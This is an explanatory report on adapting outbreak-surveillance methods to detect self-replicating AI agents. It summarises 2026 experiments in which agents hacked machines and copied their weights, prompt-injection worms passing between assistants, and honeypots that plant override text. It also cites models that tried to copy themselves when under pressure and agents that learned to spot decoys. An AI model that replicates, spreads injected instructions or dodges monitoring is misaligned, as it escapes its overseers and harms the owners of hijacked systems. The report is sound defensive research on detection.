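# Detecting the spread of self-replicating AI agents with disease outbreak surveillance methods

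## What would a surveillance system for spreading AI agents have to detect?

Disease surveillance is the routine collection and analysis of health data, such as daily clinic visits, so that officials notice an outbreak early enough to act. In much of it, a computer compares today's count with the count expected for the time of year and raises an alarm when the gap is too large. In laboratory tests, researchers have had AI agents break into a computer and install a working copy of themselves, which then did the same to the next computer. An agent that did this on the open internet would leave evidence that could be counted, such as hijacked machines or stolen accounts, and those counts might rise much as clinic visits do during an outbreak. Whether outbreak statistics could detect the rise in time depends first on what is spreading.

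An AI agent is a program built around a language model, an AI system that produces text. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop: it plans, acts through tools, reads the results and plans again. An agent has two main parts, the model and the harness. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and usually needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU) to run well. The harness is ordinary code that connects the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it is small and easy to copy. The weights are harder to copy and run, but agents could get around this in more than one way.

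### Three kinds of spread

An agent can install its own model weights on the machines it spreads to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single prompt and a target machine with a deliberate security flaw. In the successful runs, the agent found the flaw, extracted login details, copied the weights and harness to the new machine and started the model there. Sometimes it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them. Either way, the new copy did not depend on anyone else, so a defender would have to disable every copy separately.

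Hardware limits this route. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that a full language model is nothing like a small worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human input), because it needs so much computing power. The objection is fair for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get itself or another model running on eight of nine types of cheap connected device. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days.

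An agent can also copy itself without copying its model's weights. The new copy then consists of a harness and an access key, a password for using a model that a company runs on its own servers. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists stolen keys among the ways agents could multiply. Copying with a key is the natural route for commercial models, since an agent that reaches its model only through a key has no weights to send. (When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT, the agents installed a different, openly available model on the target.) These copies need hardly any hardware, but the company can cut them all off by cancelling the key.

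A self-replicating agent could spread without putting the model's weights on every machine it infects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment with an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, in which infected machines with GPUs could run the model for later copies elsewhere on the network. Such a worm would not depend on an outside company that could cancel its API key.

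The last kind of spread copies only text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an attacker who plants an instruction in a web page, where an AI tool reads it while helping a user. If the instruction includes an order to pass itself on, it can spread in the way *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes. An assistant reads a poisoned report and stores the instruction in its long-term memory. When its user later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant writes the instruction into it. A colleague's assistant reads that document, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's main experiments, the assistants also sent each new document through the attacker's server, which put a clean copy of the instruction back in. The assistants never had direct contact with one another.

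An agent replicates across compute when it copies its weights to a new machine or starts copies of itself that call a hosted model, because either way more copies are running afterwards. An instruction that spreads between assistants does not count, because it changes whose orders they follow but adds no new assistants. Air and colleagues make the same distinction and call self-spreading prompts "a different threat model from models copying themselves."

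Crawley and Tanaka use a wider definition. They count as a new member any AI system that joins the population and can help it grow, including one that was already running. They have in mind an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues cite investigators' figures of roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board and about 700 in the attack. The wider count may well be better for estimating harm, but the narrower one is easier to use for surveillance, because a hijacked machine, an abused key and a subverted assistant appear in different records.

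Moving a file of weights doesn't add to the narrow count until there is another active system that can help add others. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and all its internal helpers as one member. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a task that checks whether an agent's copy can carry out the same copying task. A copy that fails doesn't spread further, like a patient who infects no one.

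The system would also have to detect whether replication is authorized, and a count of agents can't show this. Replication is unauthorized when an agent starts more running copies of itself on computers without the permission of whoever is responsible for the agent or the computers. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, and there was nothing improper about that number.

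### From clinic visits to an alarm

Suppose a city health department wants early notice of stomach illness. It starts with a case definition, which here is any clinic visit mainly for vomiting or diarrhoea. The definition is deliberately loose, so it includes some people with hangovers, and it requires no laboratory test.

Every evening the clinics send in their totals, which form a data stream. In recent weeks the totals have averaged 20 visits a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual scatter around the average) of 4, and this is the baseline. The department sets its alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which is 32 visits. On Thursday the clinics report 37, and the alarm goes off.

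Someone then has to call and find out the cause. One clinic may have entered a week of old records in a single afternoon, or thirteen of the patients may have eaten at the same wedding. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* (Zareie, Poorolajal et al., 2023) reduces the statistical part to two steps, estimating the expected number and testing the observed number against it. It traces the fixed-multiple rule in this example to control charts that Walter Shewhart published in 1931. Later algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the expected number. In all of them, an alarm is a reason to investigate, and the investigation may find only a fault in the reporting.

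For agents, a cloud provider might define a case as a rented server running a language model its customer did not install. The provider would count such servers each day and have an engineer investigate when the count jumped.

Seven terms describe how well such a system works and how fast the thing it looks for is growing.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of outbreaks that the system detects | It detects 8 of 10 outbreaks: 80% |
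| False alarm rate | Share of time periods without an outbreak in which the algorithm raises an alarm | Alarms on 18 of 900 quiet days: 2% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that turn out to be real outbreaks | 8 real outbreaks among 26 alarms: 31% |
| Timeliness | Time from the start of an outbreak to the first correct alarm | Start on 1 March, alarm on 6 March: 5 days |
| Doubling time | Time in which the number of running copies doubles | 50 copies on Monday, 100 on Wednesday: 2 days |
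| Generation time | Average time between one copy starting to run and the copies it makes starting to run | A copy starts at noon, its two copies at 1 pm and 3 pm: 2 hours |
| Reproduction number | Average number of new copies that one copy produces | 10 copies produce 15: 1.5 |

The figures for sensitivity, false alarms and predictive value describe an imaginary system that raises one alarm for each outbreak it detects. It raises false alarms on only 2% of quiet days, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false because quiet days are much more common than outbreaks.

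Doubling time can be calculated from the generation time and the reproduction number. If every copy takes the same time T to produce R others, the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln R. With a generation time of two hours, the population doubles every two hours if the reproduction number is 2, and about every fourteen and a half hours if it is 1.1. If the reproduction number is 1 or below, the spread does not sustain itself.

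A fast chain of copies does not prove fast growth. One chain in the experiments of Air and colleagues passed through three new machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. But each copy had only one further target, so the reproduction number could not exceed 1 and the run gives no doubling time.

Two papers estimate the reproduction number for travelling instructions. *AgentWorm* (2026) calculates that an agent in contact with five others, with a 40% chance of taking over each, infects an average of 5 × 0.40 = 2 per round of contacts. This is a projection for an idealised network in which every agent has the same number of contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counted actual transmissions among 30 simulated users' assistants and found that assistants infected early on each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. However, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the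 busiest fifth caused 69% of transmissions. Total infections rose in roughly a straight line, about one every two time steps, because assistants only occasionally encountered infected documents, so an alarm designed to detect accelerating growth would have had little to detect.

### One bad agent, or a change in a population

Security teams already have tools for finding individual agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that searches office computers for unapproved AI agents. It combines several kinds of evidence, including network connections, program behaviour and configuration files, because each kind misses some agents. Network traffic, for instance, can't reveal a model that runs entirely on the local machine. Version 0.3.0 mistakenly treated a common developer setting, the address of a company's AI gateway, as a sign of a live connection to a model, so on machines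 with that setting, every interpreter that ran a command looked like an agent.

Disease surveillance is used to find out whether there are more cases than chance would explain. Wastewater testing is a clear example. *Synthetic Wastewater Epidemiology Data Generation using Patterns-of-Life Simulation* (2026) explains that laboratories can cover a town's whole population, including people without symptoms, by analysing its sewage for genetic traces of a disease instead of testing individuals.

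This approach tolerates a lot of error, as long as the error is steady. A detector that wrongly flags 20 innocent machines every day produces a baseline of 20. If a detector misses nine copies out of ten, growth from 100 copies to 800 will still show up as a rise from 10 to 80.

The drawback is that a single case, or a handful, disappears in the noise. With the same baseline of 20 flags a day and threshold of 32, an average day needs 13 extra flags to set off the alarm. If the detector finds one copy in ten, that takes about 130 copies. One copy reaches that number in about seven doublings, which take 14 hours if copies double every two hours and two weeks if they double every two days. Far fewer copies would set off the alarm in a data stream that is normally near zero. An agent that does great damage on one machine without copying itself would cause no rise, so catching it remains a job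 for the individual detector. The two methods can be combined, since the detector's daily total across thousands of machines is itself a data stream.

A further difficulty is that whether a cluster grows can depend on its size. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, an attempt to add agents succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the population drops out in each interval through shutdown, lost access or exhausted budgets. A population of N agents working separately changes by N(κq − μ) per interval, so it grows only if q exceeds μ/κ, whatever its size. When the agents pool their efforts, q rises with N. In one of the paper's illustrations, the break-even probability μ/κ is 0.20. A group of 16 agents has a 0.10 chance of success and dies out, while a group larger than about 463 grows.

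The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for real agents. If the mechanism is real, though, an agent's reproduction number can change, so a series of clusters that each died out would not be a good reason to ignore the next one.

### The state of the direct evidence

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of a disease surveillance algorithm on replicating AI agents, and there is no known outbreak to test one on. Crawley and Tanaka present their takeoff as a prediction, made before anyone had observed one. The agents that Air and colleagues tested copied themselves because the researchers prompted them to, and each target was a practice system with a security flaw built in.

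The closest existing work is *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies a standard outbreak detection method, the cumulative sum, to groups of AI agents to catch harmful group habits. The method tracks quantities such as the inequality of rewards among the agents, and adds up small excesses over the baseline until the total crosses a threshold. Its data come from a ledger of the agents' actions, but a replicator on strangers' machines would not record its actions in one.

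Other work is related but does not answer the question. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measures transmission much as an epidemiologist would but does not test an alarm. Wu and colleagues inserted unsafe work histories into agents and saw harmful actions rise from 0–5% of tasks to 40–95%, but they state that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade. *EpiGuard* (2026) does the reverse, using AI agents to forecast outbreaks of human disease.

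The case for or against surveillance therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Replication experiments indicate how fast copies could appear. Researchers can use decades of real and simulated disease data to estimate how often outbreak algorithms miss an outbreak, raise a false alarm or detect an outbreak too late. Earlier computer worms are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because they copied themselves across real networks. However, a worm with a fixed method of attack is easier to recognise than an agent that works out a new one for each machine.

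## How fast do AI agents spread in tests?

AI agents spread at very different speeds in the 2026 tests, and the faster copies multiply, the less time a surveillance system has to raise an alarm. One agent made a working copy of itself on a new machine roughly every 50 minutes, while an AI worm took about five days to reach half of a small network. Agents on cheap home devices would probably be slower still. Much of the difference comes from the hardware and from how much each agent had to find out for itself.

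### From separate skills to working copies

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 set of tests, measured whether AI models could do the work that replication requires, but not how fast they could spread. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided this work into four parts: obtaining resources, taking a copy of the model's weights, installing it on other computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks and gave them to five leading models. The models completed many of the tasks and were improving rapidly, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating.

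In RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. This threshold is lenient, since an agent that succeeds on only 7% of tries would meet it. A replicator also has to complete every step in sequence, and five steps with even odds would all succeed only about 3% of the time. RepliBench scored the steps separately, so its results don't show how often an agent would complete the whole sequence or how long that would take.

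Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research tested the steps together in more than 1,000 experiments. They counted a run as a success if the copy on the new machine answered requests. The table gives their results for the first machine attacked. The Claude and GPT models copied an open Qwen model rather than themselves.

| Model | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
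|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |

Within one family of models, the rate rose from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026. Refusals substantially affect the rates for some other models. GPT-5.4, for example, declined 46 of its 82 runs. It seems right to count refusals as failures for a model that nobody has tampered with. But someone who wanted to release a replicator could retrain an open model not to refuse, so the higher rates are a better guide to the risk of deliberate misuse.

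To be a replicator, a copy must be able to make further copies as well as answer requests. When the researchers ran copies of the largest Qwen model on a second machine, 9% of runs without a refusal produced another working copy, and on a third machine 6% did. In most of these runs, the researchers' own software started each new round. When the agent had to start its successor itself, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

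The 50-minute figure comes from the chain mentioned earlier, in which the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from Canada to three new machines in the United States, Finland and India. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each hop took about 50 minutes on average, and Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes for replications in general. According to Palisade, crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in one region, although borders would make it difficult for anyone to shut the copies down.

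To turn a success rate into a speed, suppose every running copy attacks one new machine every 50 minutes and succeeds with probability p. Each round multiplies the number of copies by 1 + p, so the doubling time is 50 × ln 2 / ln(1 + p) minutes. With Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, the number of copies doubles in 58 minutes. Doubling takes two hours at a success rate of 33% and about ten hours at 6%.

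Palisade's public simulator similarly uses the measured times and success rates. In it, The Decoder reports, Opus reached 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which works out to a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

The targets were also very easy. Each had a single flaw and no defensive software, and the prompt named the machine to attack. On the open internet, an agent would first have to find a server that it could reach and break into and that had a GPU large enough for the model. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

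### A worm that had to look for its targets

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) left more of the work to the agent in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The group, led from the University of Toronto, ran the 33-machine worm experiment mentioned earlier on a network that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. The worm started without information about the network's layout or any machine's weaknesses. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days without human help.

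On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. It reached half the network in about five days. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations. Each generation took roughly 33 hours, about 40 times as long as one of Palisade's hops.

Guan and colleagues attribute the pace to the hundreds of calls to the language model that each target required. Conventional worms make no such calls, and one of them, WannaCry, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. Only 44% of the AI worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the code the model wrote. But other copies tried again on the machines where an attempt had failed, and once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a working copy of itself 88% of the time.

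The number of copies rose roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as the worm ran short of machines it could break into. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found similar linear growth among its simulated assistants. Both results differ from the expected start of an epidemic, in which every copy makes further copies at a constant rate and growth accelerates until targets become scarce.

Growth may have been linear because all the copies shared a pool of GPUs, so each new copy extended the worm's reach without adding computing power. The network also had only 33 machines. That leaves room for just five doublings, which is too few to show much of a growth curve. This result doesn't show that AI worms in general grow linearly.

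The shared pool may also have made the worm spread faster. Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker who started with a single capable machine could face a bottleneck that their worm avoided. They tested the missing step separately on machines with their own GPUs, where the worm installed the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

Other conditions more clearly favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. On a real company's network, the worm would waste time on many machines it could not break into. The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding, so it left recognisable traces, but this did not hinder it because the network had no defenders.

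### Small models on home devices

Both of these experiments relied on data-centre GPUs. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, looked at whether a replicator could instead run on devices like smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to have a "doubling time of days", but they did not observe a population doubling.

The expectation is plausible given how slowly such devices run a model. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a test in which researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 1,400 an hour. If an attack takes 300 calls to the model and each call produces only 100 tokens, attacking a single target would take about 21 hours, even without any failures.

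In another test, models tried to copy themselves across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only openly available model to complete the full cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The machines had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests.

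A more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. His objection about self-replication seems right, at least for this test. The model never ran on the eight machines it was spreading to, so they were not a population that could have grown by itself.

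The warning is about what small models will soon be able to do. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They roughly estimate that a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Even if they are right about the date, the speed of spread is still a guess. A doubling time of "days" could mean two days or ten, so ten doublings could take from 20 to 100 days.

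### Instructions that pass between agents

An instruction can spread from one agent to another without moving a large file or needing new hardware. This doesn't count as replication in the narrow sense, because it adds no running copies, but the instruction could spread quickly through agents that are already running.

*AgentWorm* tested such an instruction on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The instruction took hold in 63% of 2,250 trials across five language models. For one of the three routes tested, the rate was 82%. Adapted versions worked about as well on a second, independently written agent program, so the weakness is not unique to OpenClaw.

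The instruction also passed down chains of up to five agents. When a chain died out, it was usually because the agents had changed the wording as they passed it on, until the instruction no longer worked. An instruction sent as a link to a fixed web page avoids this problem because every agent reads the same text.

The reproduction numbers in *AgentWorm* are the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of success. At the overall success rate of 63%, two contacts give a reproduction number of 1.26, barely enough to sustain the spread, and five give 3.15. *AgentWorm* measured the success rate, but the number of contacts is an assumption that affects the result just as much. The calculation also assumes that every agent in a chain is equally likely to infect the next, although in the experiments the spread weakened further along the chain.

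This kind of reproduction number also doesn't measure speed, because the model counts rounds of contact instead of hours. With a reproduction number of 2, the number of new infections doubles every round. Ten doublings would take ten hours if agents exchanged messages hourly, but ten days if they did so daily.

Defences are less reassuring here than in the other experiments. OpenClaw has an isolation setting that stopped the attack completely, but the researchers found no public configurations that enabled the controls needed to stop it.

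### How much time a detector would have

Suppose the aim is to notice a replicator before it reaches 1,000 copies. Starting from one copy, it would pass that number on its tenth doubling, when there would be 1,024 copies.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to about 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy makes another every 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 8 hours |
| Same pace, but 33% of attempts succeed | 2 hours | 20 hours |
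| Same pace, but 6% of attempts succeed | 10 hours | 4 days |
| Home devices, if "days" means three | 3 days | 30 days |
| The Toronto worm's early pace, continued in a straight line | Not constant | 10 months |

The eight-hour figure is an extreme case that holds only if every copy, including the first, immediately finds a suitable machine, breaks into it on the first attempt, and repeats this without pause. If this continued for a full day, there would be more than 400 million copies. Guan and colleagues estimate that shipments of the GPU classes they used are in the millions, so the supply of machines would run out long before then.

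The spread would slow as vulnerable machines became scarce, well before they ran out. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, and failed attacks took as long as successful ones, an 81% success rate would fall to about 8%. Reaching 1,000 copies would then take three days instead of ten hours. Searching for targets would add more time.

The Toronto worm reached half of its 33 machines in five days, or about 3.3 a day. At that steady rate, it would take around 300 days to reach 1,000 machines. If the growth was exponential instead, the number of copies doubled every 30 hours and would reach 1,000 in under two weeks. Five days of data from one small network are not enough to tell which would happen on a larger one.

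Linear growth leaves much more time for detection but produces a much weaker signal, because the number of new cases each day stays the same. In the earlier example, the baseline was 20 flags a day and the detector found one copy in ten. If the data stream counted each machine only once, the worm would add one flag every three days, too few for any sensible threshold to pick out. A count of all currently infected machines would eventually show the rise if the baseline stayed stable for long enough.

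Fast exponential growth causes the opposite problem. If the alarm goes off above 32 flags, triggering it on an average day takes 13 extra flags, or about 130 new copies that day. On home devices with a doubling time of three days, only about a fifth of all copies are new each day, so the total would already be about 630 and would reach 1,000 two days later. At Palisade's pace, nearly every copy would be less than a day old, and the total would go from 130 to 1,000 in about two and a half hours. The whole rise from one copy to 1,000 could happen between two daily counts. By comparison, Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion.

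The fastest replicators may be easier to detect in other ways. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that a current large model could not spread covertly because it needs so much storage and computing power, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is somewhat convincing for the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. It is much less convincing for a small model running on a television, where the doubling time is also likely to be longest.

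### Outside the laboratory

All of these speeds were measured in laboratories or calculated from laboratory results, and none of the studies reports a replicator that sustained itself outside a laboratory. Wu and colleagues cite figures for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but these count the agents that took part, not the copies that agents made, so they don't measure the rate of replication.

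The experiments also began with researchers telling an agent to spread. Air and colleagues note that no model in the AI Security Institute's tests tried to replicate unprompted, although the models' measured ability to do so climbed from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure in their work. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking.

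Who starts the spread affects how fast it happens as well as how often. A criminal could give the first copy a list of vulnerable machines, removing much of the search that Air and colleagues expect to be the bottleneck. An agent acting on its own would have to do that search itself, and if it ran on a company's closed model, it would first have to obtain its own weights or install a different model instead.

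## What traces would spreading agents leave, and who could count them?

A spreading agent has to find computers, break into them and get a model running, and each step leaves traces in somebody's records. An outbreak detection algorithm can use those traces only after someone has decided what counts as one case and started counting cases every day. At least seven kinds of record could be counted this way.

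| Data stream | One case | Who holds it | Spread it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers | An attack that behaves like an AI agent's | Security researchers, security companies, cloud providers | Any kind that breaks into machines | Agents that never meet a decoy, or that recognise one |
| Traffic to unused internet addresses | A machine that starts probing them | Universities, network operators | Spread by wide, random scanning | Agents that choose targets from a list or stay inside one network |
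| GPU use and billing | A rented server running a model its customer did not install | Cloud providers and their customers | Copies that run their own weights | Home devices and privately owned machines |
| Stolen access keys | A key with use that its owner cannot explain | Model companies and the keys' owners | Copies that call a hosted model | Copies that run an open model |
| Transfers of model weights | A machine that unexpectedly sends or fetches a model-sized file | Network operators, model-sharing sites | Copies that carry or download weights | Small models, and copies that use a key |
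| Abuse complaints | A machine that someone reports for attacking others | Hosting companies, internet providers | Any kind that attacks outsiders | Attacks that nobody notices or reports |
| Developers' own logs | An agent that starts copies nobody approved | AI companies | Copies of hosted models | Open models on other people's machines |

A single case in any of these streams is weak evidence of replication, because human criminals also steal keys, scan networks and hijack GPUs. Every stream would therefore have a baseline of ordinary crime. Instructions that pass from one assistant to another would rarely appear in the table's streams, because they can spread without a break-in. Only the companies that run the assistants could see the same text recurring across conversations.

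### Palisade's honeypot

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so any attempt to log in is suspect. But it is hard to tell AI agents from the simple programs that constantly attack every exposed server. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe a system they built at Palisade Research to tell them apart. They started from Cowrie, an existing honeypot that imitates a server with remote login, and planted instructions in its welcome message, some of its files and the output of common commands.

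An agent built on a language model can read the honeypot's instructions and may obey them, whereas an ordinary attack program ignores them because it can't understand them. If an attacker obeyed, the honeypot prompted it to reveal its original orders.

A human attacker could also read the text and respond as an AI agent would, so the researchers measured how quickly each attacker responded. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while human testers took several seconds. Speed alone would not have identified AI agents, since the simple attack programs were even faster, averaging 0.67 seconds. The combined test picks out attackers that understand the text and answer too quickly to be human.

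The wording of the planted text strongly affected how often it worked. In laboratory tests on agents built on GPT-4o, an order to ignore previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one design of agent and 6% of the time on another. Text presented as an important message worked every time on both. Attempts to get an agent to reveal its orders succeeded 40% of the time.

Reworr and Volkov ran the honeypot at 10 internet addresses in various countries. They gave it domain names that looked sensitive and listed it on search engines that hackers use to find targets. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 possible AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attempts.

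Even the eight may not all have been agents. One attacker obeyed a planted instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, which fits an agent. Another also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was more likely a person. When agents are this rare, even a tiny error rate makes most detections false. The true number could also be higher than eight, because the honeypot could not recognise an agent that ignored the planted instruction.

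### Later counts

These early figures come from a trial that ended by January 2025. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts. It listed 14 "potential" agents, which had obeyed a planted instruction, and 3 "confirmed" ones, which had also answered quickly enough. The 14 came from only seven internet addresses, two of which accounted for eight. The dashboard seems to count attempts rather than attackers, so the 14 may represent only about seven separate attackers.

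By early 2026 the total had passed 21 million attempts, but the counts were still 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). Perhaps hardly any agents were attacking servers like these, or perhaps agents had stopped following the planted instructions, which is plausible because developers increasingly train models to resist them. In the second case, the count would stay flat even during a real outbreak, much as a laboratory test can stop working when a virus mutates.

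Evidence from late 2026 suggests that Palisade's figures are now a poor guide to how common such attacks are. On 23 November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over the previous three weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud security company that sells protection against such attacks but also investigates them directly.

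Two days later, Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for publicly exposed copies of 15 programs that let language models carry out attacks. Repeating the same search every day produces a data stream, which is closer to what an outbreak algorithm needs. However, the scans count attack tools that someone left visible, so the count could rise because more criminals had installed them, without any agent copying itself.

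### Better decoys, and more of them

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built a newer kind of decoy that doesn't depend on agents obeying planted orders. Their services hold something an attacker wants, such as login details, and release it only after the attacker fills in certain fields. These may include the name of the connecting model and a short written record of the change the attacker is making. Language models word and organise such records differently, so the text helps identify the model even if the agent gives a false name.

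The method identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time and, in a separate experiment, the right harness out of four 92% of the time. Using it for surveillance would be a little like telling strains of a virus apart. If forty attacks all used the same model and harness, they could be one replicator spreading, or forty criminals using the same popular tool. Forty attacks by a mixture of models would probably come from many unrelated attackers. The method picks the closest match among models it has samples of, so it could mislabel a model that somebody has retrained.

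Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt described what to look for, compared with 19% without that help.

The number of decoys matters as much as their quality. Suppose a million servers look worth attacking and ten of them are decoys. A thousand copies that each attack a random one of these servers every 50 minutes would make about 29,000 attempts a day but hit a decoy only once every three or four days. If 10,000 of the million servers were decoys, the copies would hit one about 290 times a day. Amazon already runs a network of tens of thousands of decoy sensors, called MadPot, so 10,000 decoys is realistic for a big cloud provider but not for a small research group.

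The same activity can look very different depending on whether the operator counts sessions or attacking addresses. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* describes 80,469 sessions recorded over eleven days, starting on 28 December 2025, by decoys that the security company GreyNoise runs. All came from two internet addresses used to search for poorly protected AI models. A chart of sessions would have looked like the start of an epidemic, even though counting addresses would have given only two cases.

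### Networks, hardware and complaints

Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused internet address, so traffic arriving there usually comes from a mistake or a program that is scanning at random. An observer who watches one in every 256 addresses will see about one in 256 random probes, which is enough to detect a worm that sends millions. AI agents may send far fewer because they spend so long on each target, and an agent that finds likely targets through a search engine doesn't need to contact unused addresses at all. Watching these addresses would work best for detecting a replicator that scans at random, as older worms did.

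GPU use is harder for a replicator to avoid if it runs its own weights. Cloud providers continuously measure the use of their machines, but a hijacked GPU running a language model can look much like a customer's GPU running a chatbot. Often only the customer knows that the model shouldn't be there. An unexpected bill might alert them if the agent has rented new servers in their name, but the bill may not change if the agent has moved onto a server they already rent by the month.

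Large transfers of model weights are the easiest to notice. An office server that suddenly sent out the 119 gigabytes of Palisade's largest Qwen model would look odd, but a model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, is only about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. Agents can also download weights from a public site, where their requests would mix with those of lawful users.

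Abuse complaints cover a wider range of machines than most of these records. Someone who notices an attack can look up which company provides the attacking machine's internet connection and complain to that company, even if the machine is a television in a private home. One noisy machine can cause hundreds of complaints, so a provider would do better to count the machines complained about than the complaints themselves. Either count would miss quiet machines that cause no complaints.

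### Keys and developers' logs

Stolen keys are the best place to look for agents that copy only their harness and rely on a hosted model. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to model companies, and targeted the databases where it stores the keys for those companies' services. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy server for building AI agents, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its agent. Both reports show that a baseline of theft already exists, but neither shows an agent stealing keys to multiply.

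The model company sees every request made with a key but may not know which ones the owner approved, and the owner may have poor records. Zenity Labs found that the standard logs on agent platforms from Amazon and Microsoft leave out the internet address of whoever is using the agent unless the customer changes the settings. A company can avoid part of this problem by leaving a decoy key where only an intruder would find it, so that any use of the key is a case. The number of keys in use still doesn't show how many copies there are, since a thousand copies could share one key.

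Developers' logs could reveal more than any other data source, because they record what an agent did and which account it used. In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using its Claude Code agent in a campaign against about thirty organisations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the logs' advantage to shrink as attackers split their work among several companies' models. They cite a study in which dividing a malicious coding task between two models raised the success rate from 3% with one model to 43%.

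Outsiders can rarely see these logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, involved a total of six days of work on OpenAI's premises. That may be enough to reconstruct one incident, but it can't provide a daily count. The company would have to produce that itself, and it might be reluctant to publish bad numbers.

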